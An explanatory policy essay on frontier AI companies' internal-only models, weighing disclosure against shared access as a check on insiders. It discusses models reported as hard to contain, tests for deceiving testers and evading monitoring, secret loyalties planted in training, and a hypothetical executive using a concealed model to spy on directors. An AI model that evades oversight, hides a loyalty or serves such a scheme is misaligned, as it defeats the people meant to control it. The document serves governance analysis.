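# Disclosing internal AI capabilities instead of sharing access to them

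## Internal-only AI models and the advantage they give insiders

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. These companies have a working model for some time before they sell it, and in the meantime their staff use it to write code, analyse data and run experiments for the next model. Some models may never go on sale. People with access to an unreleased model can do things that competitors, customers and governments cannot do and may not know are possible.

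One proposed remedy is for the company to tell a regulator, or for its managers to tell the board, that a model exists, what it can do and how staff use it, without giving them access to it. People who work on the problem disagree about whether such disclosure would restrain anyone. Much of the disagreement is about how companies use models before release.

### Use inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment requires real use, such as writing the company's code, so a model that is only being tested does not yet count. A deployed model is internal-only for as long as nobody outside the company can use it, whether or not the public later gets access.

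A model's internal-only status is often temporary. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release, and the company finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 but kept it internal until early 2024. A developer can also plan from the start to keep models internal. Safe Superintelligence has announced that its one product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that it won't release any of the models it builds along the way. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep more models internal for commercial reasons. AI researchers are a frontier developer's scarcest labour, so a model that can do their work may be more valuable inside the company than as a product. Selling the model would also let competitors use it.

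Much of the safety work on a model pays off commercially when the model is released. Before selling a model, a developer typically trains it to refuse harmful requests and restricts some of what it can do. If a released model fails, customers complain and the company's reputation suffers. These incentives are weaker for models used only inside the company, and because safeguards often make a model less capable, developers face some pressure to do without them. An internal model may also have access to much more, including the company's computing clusters, code, databases, and even the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its own successor. Stix and colleagues admitted that much of this was conjecture, since companies had published very little about internal use.

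Keeping a model internal also limits who learns what it can do. When a model is released, many different people try things on it, and its abilities soon become common knowledge. With an internal-only model, staff may discover its abilities and faults only by working with it, and outsiders learn only what staff choose to tell them.

Some internal models are helpful-only, meaning that they comply with any request, including a harmful one, because the developer has left out the training that teaches a model to refuse. Companies experiment with these models in their research and do not offer them to the public. If a company builds its internal tools on one, ordinary employees can get help that the public version would refuse to give. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 essay by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of image generators, whose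 helpful-only versions will produce a photorealistic picture of any scene.

An insider could gain an advantage even without a helpful-only model by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request to a chatbot and shape its answers. An employee with that access could instruct the model always to act in that employee's interest. In a milder case, the system prompt of Grok 3, a public model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. That instruction came to light, but it might not have in an internal model used only by, say, forty employees.

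Stix and colleagues distinguish between giving access to an internal model to the whole company, to selected teams, and to a few people at the top. The narrowest case they list is the chief executive alone, without the board. A person or small group has exclusive access to a powerful capability when no one else can use it. Restricting access means fewer people can misuse or leak the model, but it also leaves fewer witnesses, and the executive is likely to have chosen them.

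### The gap in late 2026

In early 2025 a large gap between internal and public models was mostly a forecast, but by November 2026 employees were describing one to reporters. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they had released, and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. They also said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

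People inside and outside both companies also debated whether to keep training frontier models but deploy future ones only internally. Neither company ruled that out. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Not releasing a model looks like the most cautious policy to the public, but it would also turn insiders' temporary advantage into a lasting one.

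Anonymous employees are not fully reliable sources, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. But some of the evidence is public, because both companies have published solutions to famous mathematics problems that they solved using unreleased models.

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by 21 September the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. The pace surprised the company's own mathematicians. On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger batch of results, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits to an "internal frontier model". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, counted 722 papers. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000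 problems and sorted the output into 372 groups. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes researchers' objections to the model staying closed.

Anthropic's best-known result, on the Riemann hypothesis, took longer. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of those points behave as it predicts, and in August an unreleased research version of Anthropic's model Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. But on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a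 computer check every step of an argument. The Lean community certified it the next day, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what a model can do than Alpöge's work with Claude. Most of them came from a single prompt each, whereas Alpöge spent months steering Claude with expert knowledge and deserves part of the credit. Neither case shows how wide the gap is, because outsiders cannot test the unreleased models on problems they choose. The companies also decided what to show and when. Alpöge mentioned a constraint, discussed with Anthropic's leadership, on the timing of the announcement.

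Mathematical results are also unusually easy for outsiders to verify. Anyone with enough computing power can check a Lean proof without access to the model that wrote it. It is hard to think of an equivalent for persuasion or strategic planning. For breaking into computers, the equivalent would be a working attack, which a company should not publish just to show that its claims are true.

### How exclusive access could become power

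The concern is that insiders with a lead in pure mathematics may have a similar lead in skills that decide contests, such as finding flaws in software, persuading people, or building the next model. The lead in mathematics would not put them in charge by itself.

The last of these advantages can compound against rivals. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a short calculation in which algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, grows as E(t) = E₀ × kᵗ, with t in years. They set k to 3 at the ordinary pace, so each year the same performance needs a third of the computing power. If an internal model doing AI research raises k to 9, an ordinary year's progress takes half a year, the solution of 9ᵗ = 3. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it is a doubling, because 9 is 3 squared. Tripling the rate would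 make k equal to 27 and shorten the year to four months. The speed-up is an assumption, so the result is not a forecast. More important for disclosure, these gains come from better software and need no new data centre, so an outsider watching construction sites and chip orders would not see them.

An insider with an internal-only AI model needs fewer people to act against a board or a state. Corporate wrongdoing usually requires some people to do the work and others to keep quiet about it, and it leaves a paper trail. A coup has traditionally needed many conspirators. In both cases, the people involved can refuse or talk. An AI system that does what its user wants removes many of these obstacles.

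Stix and colleagues imagine an executive who, with a few trusted researchers, has unrestricted use of the company's next model. To extend their example, suppose the model turns out to be very good at finding unknown flaws in common software, and the executive tells the board that it is a coding assistant, not yet ready for customers. The group needs no one else's agreement to use the model. They first use it to read a competitor's plans, which feels like ordinary business carried a bit too far. Later they read the directors' messages, so the executive goes into each meeting knowing who is wavering and why. When a minister proposes an inquiry into the company, the minister's private correspondence appears in the press.

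The story is hypothetical, but it shows where a duty to report might be effective, because the whole scheme depends on one false description given to the board. It also shows the weakness of such a duty, since the person who writes the report has the most to hide.

### Insider misuse and loss of control

The model in that story does what its user asks, and the danger comes from the user. Most public discussion of dangerous AI is instead about loss of control, in which the system pursues goals that nobody gave it. Stix and colleagues treat the two as separate scenarios, as does METR, which adds theft of the model as a further danger. Loss of control is no longer only theoretical. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

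Evidence about the risk of losing control of a model can be nearly useless for assessing the risk that insiders will misuse it. A regulator who fears loss of control will ask whether the model deceives its testers, evades monitoring, or could copy itself to another machine. An executive plotting to misuse the model would want one that passes all of those tests. To assess insider misuse, the regulator needs to know who can use the model, who can switch off its refusals or rewrite its system prompt, what records of use exist, and who besides the users reads them. Legislators wrote most of the current reporting rules with loss of control in mind, so a company could report thoroughly on its model's behaviour while disclosing rather little about the company's own conduct.

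An insider who replaces human helpers with AI systems also makes loss of control more likely, because few people are left to watch those systems.

### How much outsiders receive

The direct way to break a monopoly on a capability is to share it. If the software makers in the story had the same model, they could find and fix the flaws, and the executive would lose most of the advantage. But others with the model could look for flaws to exploit, and every additional holder is another place it can leak from. The spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, including hostile ones, is called proliferation, and it may arm someone worse than the insiders.

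Disclosing a model's capabilities carries a little of the same risk as sharing access to it. METR concedes that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection, and compares disclosure to the handling of newly found software flaws, which responsible finders do not immediately make public. It still wants developers to publish their plans for disclosing dangerous capabilities and limiting the risks of internal use.

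There are several options between saying nothing about a model and giving open access to it, as the flaw-finding model shows. Under disclosure, a regulator learns that the model exists, that it finds serious flaws in common software, and that five people use it. Under inspection, outsiders also check these claims by examining the model under agreed conditions, reading the usage records and interviewing staff, but they can't use the model freely. With independent use, outsiders run the model for purposes they choose themselves, so a government security team could use it to look for flaws in the software of the national power grid. Independent use gives outsiders the capability itself, while inspection adds a good deal of assurance and reveals fairly little that a thief could use.

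OpenAI's mathematical papers are closer to disclosure than to shared access. OpenAI voluntarily published the results and told the public roughly what the model could do, on its own timetable, but gave nobody outside the company access to the model.

The main dispute is over how far to go on this scale. Some would require only reports, because reports spread the least. Others would also give selected outsiders access, because they think knowing about a model without being able to use it does little to change the balance of power. Those who want inspections usually distrust any report that a company writes about itself. Some oppose mandatory disclosure altogether, arguing that the law would do more harm than the secrecy.

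## The case for reporting capabilities without sharing them

People who would require only reports rely on the difference between knowing that a model can do something and being able to do it. Suppose a company tells a regulator that its newest model can break into well-defended computer networks. Reading that doesn't enable anyone to break into a network they couldn't break into before. But network operators can make repairs sooner, the regulator can ask who is using the model, and a company director who had thought it was a coding assistant can object.

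*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September post on how its researchers use AI, reports that on 7 August the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the most serious level in its safety policy. OpenAI had responded by confining Astra to more secure research environments. The public learned this a month late, but the disclosure didn't enable attackers to do anything new.

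Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, is a fuller example. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic planned no general release because it believed wide availability would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic also published detailed test results, including a large jump in cyber ability. Software makers outside the partnership were therefore warned about the new capabilities without getting the model. It isn't a pure case of disclosure,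 since the partners got access and staff had already been using the model for six weeks.

Reports also leave more options open than access does. A regulator that has read a report can still ask for access to the model later, but once outsiders have used a model to find flaws in software, nobody can take that knowledge back. A company can also send a report to people it would never trust with the model, such as an opposition legislator or a journalist, which helps if the aim is to have many people watching.

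Perhaps the best argument for a reporting duty is that it most burdens the people it is meant to restrain. A researcher who uses an internal model to work faster loses little when a regulator hears about it, but the executive in the earlier story, who passed a flaw-finding model off as a coding assistant, loses nearly everything. This is because directors who know what the model can do will change how they communicate and ask to see the usage records.

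Reporting may also help before anyone has a plan to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a state, suggests that leaders might only contemplate seizing power when they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards could stop the opportunity from arising. Charnock and colleagues make a similar but milder claim, citing a 2005 finding by Vinten and colleagues that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. That finding is weak support, because doing one's job more carefully is very different from giving up a chance at power.

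### From report to restraint

A report can restrain a company only if the company makes the report, the report is true, and someone who understands it has both the power and the will to act. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar objection to OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June blueprint for a US federal law. It described the blueprint's list of duties as really "a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

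The executive's scheme could survive a failure at any of these points. If the executive decides when a model counts as being in use, the board may get no report at all. If it gets one, the report may repeat the story about the coding assistant. An accurate report could give the model's score on a hacking benchmark, which would tell directors nothing if they had never heard of the benchmark. A director who understands the score can demand the usage records or call a vote, but a regulator without legal powers can only write a letter. Directors who owe their seats to the executive may not want to investigate.

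An example with invented numbers shows how these steps combine. Suppose that a director, a regulator and a legislator all receive a true report, and that each independently has a 40% chance of acting on it. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Now suppose that their shared report has only a 50% chance of being true, and that nobody acts on a false one. The chance that someone acts falls to about 39%, slightly below the 40% chance with a single recipient who is certain to get a true report.

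Adding recipients does not help if the report is false. With ten recipients instead of three, the chance that at least one would act on a true report is over 99%. But the report is true only half the time, so the overall chance of action is still just under 50% and cannot exceed 50% with any number of recipients. A more reliable report does raise the overall chance. If the report is true three times in four, the original three recipients give a 59% chance of action.

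The 40% figure is less pessimistic than it looks, because it requires the recipient to understand the report, have the power to act and choose to use that power. A recipient with a 74% chance of meeting each condition would meet all three about 40% of the time.

Two of the assumptions matter a lot. The first is that the recipients decide independently, which may not be true. If all three follow the same person's lead, they count as one recipient, and a true report has a 40% chance of prompting action rather than 78%. The second is that a false report prompts nobody to act, which is too pessimistic if employees who know the truth can also read it. If staff exposed one false report in five, and the recipients then reacted as they would have to a true one, the overall chance of action would rise from 39% to 47%.

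### Three proposals from 2025

The main proposals differ in which of these steps they try to strengthen. Stix and colleagues propose "targeted transparency", in which a new board overseeing internal deployment would pass documents to the staff who have access to an internal model and, where national security is at stake, to a government agency. They include the staff because people who work with a model every day may still not know its dangerous abilities or what the company plans to do with it. Staff are also best placed to notice when someone is misusing the model.

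Both groups would get a system card, which describes what a model can do and the company's safety work on it. Companies usually publish one on the day they release a model, but under this proposal they would prepare it before internal use begins. They would also share the internal usage policy, which sets out who may use the model and under what conditions. The agency could receive more, including results of tests for dangerous capabilities and a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a given use of the model is acceptably safe. In high-stakes situations, the agency could veto some decisions about access and use. The public would get only an outline of the company's procedures, partly because Stix and colleagues worry that details would make competitors race.

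This plan has few recipients, but one of them could have real power. Its weakness here is that a usage policy lists who may use the model, so it would not reveal an executive who broke the rules. Stix and colleagues point out that having the policy does help anyone who later checks whether the company followed it. Their recommendations are for companies to adopt voluntarily, and they suggest that governments could offer incentives in return, such as better physical security for data centres or access to energy.

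Davidson and colleagues want many more people to know. They ask companies to share five kinds of information:

- what their AI systems can do, including systems in use only inside the company
- who is using AI, for what, and with how much computing power
- the model specs, which are documents describing how the developer has trained its systems to behave
- the company's safeguards against AI-enabled coups
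- the company's own assessment of how likely such a coup is

Ideally, all of this would be public. Where national security, misuse or intellectual property concerns rule that out, they consider it essential that several trusted groups still get the information. These include a significant number of the company's employees, executive branch officials, several legislators from every major party, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. Where possible, they would also include academics, allied countries, civil society groups and journalists.

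The long list makes sense because the possible plotters Davidson and colleagues consider include heads of state, military officials and company executives, so a single government agency might be working for the plotter. An opposition legislator is much less likely to be. To help keep the report accurate, they would also give auditors enough access to check what the company shares and what it redacts. And they would configure AI systems to alert independent outsiders when a user asks for help with a coup. Executives wouldn't write these alerts, but an insider could avoid them by getting hold of a version of the AI that isn't trained to send them.

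Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposes requirements that would apply only to the largest developers. Its examples of possible thresholds include annual revenue on the order of $100 million or yearly spending on research or capital of about $1 billion. These companies would publish a "secure development framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and certify that they follow it.

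Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, the two-page text released with the announcement, does not mention internal use and would barely cover it. The public plan would describe how a company develops and evaluates its models, so outsiders would learn something about procedures before release. But the company would have to publish a system card only when it deploys a new model or adds a substantial new capability to an existing one. The text does not define "deployment". Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 laws and bills and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public release, so a lawyer might argue for a broader meaning here too. On the natural reading, though, a company could keep a model internal for years without having to publish a system card.

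Insider misuse also mostly falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic limited the term to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and to models that cause significant harm by acting on their own against the intent of their developers and users. A model that reads the directors' messages because the chief executive asked it to does not fit the second category, since it is doing what its user intends.

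The ban on false statements is more useful. Anthropic's proposal would make it illegal for a company to lie about whether it follows its own framework, with civil penalties for material violations and 30 days to correct them. Anthropic reasoned that a clear legal violation would trigger existing whistleblower protections. The ban would therefore make false reports rarer and make it safer for employees to expose those that remain. But it covers only statements about compliance, so it might not apply to an executive who misdescribes a model to the board.

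OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would have outside assessors give policymakers a continuing view of "highly capable internal deployments". But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal evaluator it wants to strengthen, would test the most capable models before public release and could only recommend changes, leaving the decision to the company.

### Substitute or companion

Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies disclose their AI capabilities and also share dangerous ones with several trusted outsiders, so that no single person or group has them alone. They see transparency as a way for others to notice the danger and intervene, and they want those others to have capabilities of their own when they do.

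Stix and colleagues come closest to treating disclosure as a substitute for sharing access. They would restrict access to internal models in tiers, based on each employee's needs and possibly security clearance, and send the government agency documents about the model. The agency's possible veto makes this stronger than a duty to report alone. Anthropic's framework doesn't provide for sharing access either, but Anthropic presented it as a first step that would help policymakers decide whether they need further regulation.

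Few if any of the people who have worked out what a report should contain defend the report-only position. Delaney and colleagues, who focus on reporting, conclude that "reporting alone is not sufficient". They mean that companies also need technical safeguards and that regulators need the skill to judge what they receive. Reporting alone is still worth taking seriously as a policy, because a government that fears proliferation may well require reports and go no further.

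### What a report would contain

Charnock and colleagues give the most concrete list of what a report would cover. They define an internally deployed model more broadly than Stix and colleagues do, as any model whose work shapes the company's research, development or core infrastructure, even if the public can also use it. Their questions fall into four categories.

The capabilities section would describe how a company's internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on tests of AI research skill, and where they outperform the public models, for instance in cyber-offence. It would also give the share of the company's internal inference (the computing power it spends on running models) that goes to these internal models. The usage section would list the tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human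 expert reviews. The safety mitigations section would cover monitoring, attempts to defeat that monitoring, and scores on tests for misaligned behaviour. The governance section would cover prohibited uses, rules for employees, responses to worrying model behaviour, how the company updates its practices, and who has access, including the approximate number of people, their seniority and any tiers of access.

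Charnock and colleagues recognise that all this has costs for companies, so they pick four items to put first:

- which worrying model behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- what safety mitigations are in place
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and by what methods

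The four priorities do not include who has access. The paper says elsewhere that this information would help outsiders judge insider risk and the concentration of control over powerful systems, so the omission was not an oversight. It prioritizes the four items because they offer significant benefit with little burden or risk to companies, and much of its justification is that companies already publish similar information or must already report it. A list chosen that way will tend to follow existing rules and habits, which developed around misbehaving models. If a regulator adopted only the four priorities, the executive could answer all of them truthfully without mentioning being one of five users.

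The second priority would still do some good. An honest answer would reveal that the model finds serious flaws in software, which contradicts the story about the coding assistant. A director would then know the right question to ask but still wouldn't know the answer.

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders will find reports hard to verify, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can be used against a company whose claims turn out to be false. This is plausible for a company that expects to stay in business and subject to the courts for years, but much less so for someone trying to gain control over the people who would enforce any penalty.

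Delaney and colleagues give insiders much more attention. They organise the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, separately for misbehaving AI systems and for people.

For people, "means" covers how much the internal model adds to what someone could already do. The company would compare it with public models on tests of biological, chemical and cyber skill, and report whether it reliably refuses clearly harmful requests from authorised staff. "Motive" covers background checks, breaches of security rules, and how many people the company has flagged as a concern. "Opportunity" covers who can run the model, retrain it or access its weights, with approximate headcounts for each. The company would also report how many people can use versions with reduced safety filters, whether it logs all use and looks for unusual patterns, and whether sensitive operations need more than one person's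 approval.

All of this would go to the regulator in a confidential annex, because a detailed account of the defences would help a malicious insider get round them. Delaney and colleagues also want companies to set out the strongest arguments against their own safety conclusions and to explain any category they leave out. Without that explanation, a regulator could not tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment.

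The number of people with access to versions with reduced filters may be the most useful figure in the guide. If only two people in a company of thousands have access, a regulator has good reason to ask who they are.

The guide still overlooks threats from the top of the company. Delaney and colleagues define insiders as employees or contractors with privileged access, which would include a chief executive, but the motives they consider are grievance, ideology and spying for a foreign state. Most of the evidence of motive comes from the company monitoring its own staff, and a security team is unlikely to flag the person it works for. The defences are incomplete even against ordinary spies. The guide quotes Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that protecting against sophisticated insiders would take more security than the company had achieved.

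The triggers for a new report also leave a gap. Delaney and colleagues would not bring an already assessed model back into scope for a system prompt change alone. This is sensible for routine edits, which a company may make every week. But an insider could misuse the model through such an edit, and the company might not mention it until the next quarterly report, if at all.

### Items that would expose an insider

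In the executive's case, some of the proposed items would uncover the scheme and others would be no help at all.

| Item in an honest report | What a director could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Capabilities beyond those of public models | The "coding assistant" can break into networks |
| Number and seniority of people with access | Only a few people at the top can use it |
| Number of people with access to versions with reduced safety filters | Someone can get help that the normal version would refuse |
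| Who used the model, for what, and with how much computing power | The executive is using it heavily, for something other than coding |
| Share of internal computing power that goes to internal models | Little, unless the share jumps |
| Share of training changes that a human expert reviews | Whether someone could alter the next model unseen |
| Worrying model behaviours that the company monitors | Nothing about the executive |

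The item on use, which comes from Davidson and colleagues, is the most directly related to misuse because it records what people did with a model, whereas headcounts show only who could misuse it. The record should include computing power, which determines how much work the model can do. An executive might use a model as an adviser by asking it an occasional question, or run ten thousand copies at once and have something more like a secret department.

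Suppose a company reports that five people used the model last month, that the chief executive used 30% of the computing power, and that the stated purpose was "strategy". A thief would learn almost nothing from this, but the board would have good reason to ask for the underlying records. Companies have more reason to worry about entries that describe research, since these could reveal trade secrets to competitors or encourage them to race.

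The stated purpose is the easiest part of a report to falsify. The amount of computing power is harder to hide, because other teams in the company want the same machines and somebody has to allocate them. If a report gives both, readers can notice when a supposedly modest purpose uses an enormous amount of computing power.

### Figures that companies already publish

Companies volunteer some facts about internal use, mostly about how much of their research is now done by AI. OpenAI's September post reported that by mid-August, AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays in its research organisation for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000. OpenAI also argued in the post that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track how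 much AI is improving AI.

The same post reports that in the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. A government that orders a company to stop work on one dangerous model should probably expect much of the hardware to move to the next one. A regulator might not have guessed this, and OpenAI could share it without giving anyone a capability.

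The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) added measures such as the cost of agents relative to human labour. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that the top researchers' bills reached $23,000 a day. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models.

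Anthropic has published comparable figures. In June 2026 it described an experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic released in September, covers the share of research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The headline figure was that Claude led about a quarter of that research, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

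Outsiders have had only limited success checking such claims. METR's evaluators saw a good deal of internal evidence for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers.

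These figures are useful for judging how fast AI is advancing, but much less so for judging what insiders are doing with it, because they describe whole departments. A company could publish all of them without revealing that three executives were running a private project on its best model.

They do, however, weaken one excuse for not reporting more. OpenAI must have records of how much each person uses to know what its median researcher and its heaviest users spend. Those records have gaps, since OpenAI notes that its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents. Even so, a regulator who asked which people use the most computing power on an internal model would be asking for something close to what the company already measures.

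## The case for sharing access as well

Suppose a company truthfully reports that its executives have an AI system that plans political campaigns better than any human adviser. An opposition legislator who reads the report knows to expect trouble but still has only three aides to plan a response. The executives can use their system to predict how the legislator will react and prepare for each possibility, then do the same for every other legislator. Some people therefore argue that outsiders need access to such a capability as well as knowledge of it.

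Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this argument most fully in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They are concerned with AI that is better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers. They argue that the danger arises when a few people have much stronger capabilities than everyone else. If everyone had such AI, they say, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep the group in check.

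They expect fewer companies, and fewer people within them, to have access to the most capable AI. Rising costs may leave only one or two developers at the frontier, and a developer whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead of the rest. Many employees at these companies use powerful models today because their work requires it, but once AI does the research, perhaps only senior leaders will need access. A chief executive could also demand unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability, and a head of state could do so citing national security.

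In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that a head of state who wants to remove the checks on executive power usually faces a long struggle with courts, legislators and rivals. Having powerful AI while denying it to those opponents would be a big advantage. Daniel Filan, the host, noted that people can usually answer a fear about powerful AI by saying that others will use it to stop the wrongdoer. That answer fails when access is exclusive, because the others have worse AI.

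Davidson was less sure how far exclusive access alone would take a plotter. He thought the most obvious use would be to get advice on placing loyal AI systems in the army and the government. At that stage, a legislator with an equally good AI adviser might learn what a dull clause in a procurement contract would really allow. Later, the adviser would be much less help, because outsiders can't install their own AI on military robots that the government controls, and an AI adviser has no legal authority to carry out what it recommends. So sharing access probably has to happen early if it is going to help.

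### Coup risk and proliferation risk

Davidson and colleagues chart how the risks of a coup and of proliferation to terrorists or foreign adversaries vary with who can use a dangerous capability. They rate the coup risk as very high when only one actor has access, and strongly recommend against that arrangement. A government that worried only about proliferation would find it attractive, because one holder is easier to guard than ten.

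Giving several trusted actors access to a capability reduces the risk of a coup because they can check one another, but it adds some proliferation risk. Making the capability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access, but would also make it available to anyone who wanted to misuse it. Davidson and colleagues think most AI capabilities could be made public with negligible risk, so this trade-off concerns the minority that are dangerous.

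Davidson and colleagues warn that letting nobody use the capability avoids both risks only if nobody can get around the guardrails. A company might announce that its model refuses all hacking requests, even from staff, while the chief executive keeps a version that doesn't. Everyone else would then wrongly believe that nobody had the capability.

### Who would get which capability

Davidson and colleagues would share access least in the military domain, where their proposal is closer to inspection than to shared use. Several government bodies, from both the executive and the legislature, would oversee the development and use of AI that designs weapons. Private companies would need government supervision to do research that could enable a coup.

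Cyber capabilities would go first to people who secure critical systems, especially in AI companies and the military, and then more widely once those people had fixed the worst flaws. Searching for a flaw to repair it looks much like searching for one to exploit, so several parties would monitor the work. Two suggested safeguards are that no individual should be the only person who knows about an important flaw, and that AI should monitor whoever finds one until the repair is verifiably complete. Inside AI companies, the defenders would not include executives or the staff who do a model's final training, because those people are well placed to give it a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person. The executive in the earlier story would therefore not be authorised to look for flaws.

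Secret loyalties are also the reason to share AI research capabilities. An auditor whose AI is much weaker than the company's may be unable to find a loyalty that the company's AI has hidden. Davidson and colleagues would therefore give these capabilities to auditors, AI safety institutes and employees from several teams. No single team or small group of executives should have a significant advantage over the others, whether from better models or more computing power.

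They would share strategic planning capabilities most widely, ideally with the public. They think this is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, except possibly through extremely powerful persuasion, and that it could help people forecast a coup and work out how to prevent one. If a company doesn't make such capabilities public, "trusted actors" should get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. These would mostly be the people who receive information under the transparency proposal, plus the company's board, but here they would run the model themselves.

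A company could not meet a requirement of equal access by giving legislators last year's model, or a version that refuses questions the executives' version answers. If the company thought an AI strategic adviser too dangerous for legislators to use, its executives would have to stop using it too, or accept scrutiny of how they used it.

If trusted actors don't get access to a powerful capability, they should at least be able to monitor every use of it. The company would save the logs and transcripts and share them with several of these actors. These records would be much more detailed than a report that the chief executive used 30% of the computing power for "strategy". For example, they would include a request to find something embarrassing about a minister.

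The fallback gives outsiders no AI capability of their own, though, and they may need it to keep up with the transcripts. An executive running thousands of copies of a model could produce far more text than a regulator's staff could read. For cyber work, Davidson and colleagues expect AI to assist the human reviewers, and they want strong arguments that the system being monitored can't compromise the monitoring. Some transcripts would also be dangerous, since a log of a successful attack is close to instructions for repeating it.

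### Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic tried something close to the cyber part of this scheme when it let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in software. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

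Anthropic granted the access for defensive work. It offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. They used the model through Anthropic's own service or those of the large cloud companies, so most never had a copy of its weights.

At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz (2026), some had asked for this, fearing that publicity would attract attackers. Lawmakers and others objected that secrecy disadvantaged smaller organisations. In May, Anthropic began letting partners share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they gave software makers time to prepare fixes. Large US banks were also passing findings to community banks that had no access.

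Anthropic chose the participants, and for a while even the US government had to ask for access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described agencies trying to join while the company was feuding with the Pentagon. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, was one of the organizations with access that Anthropic had not named. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

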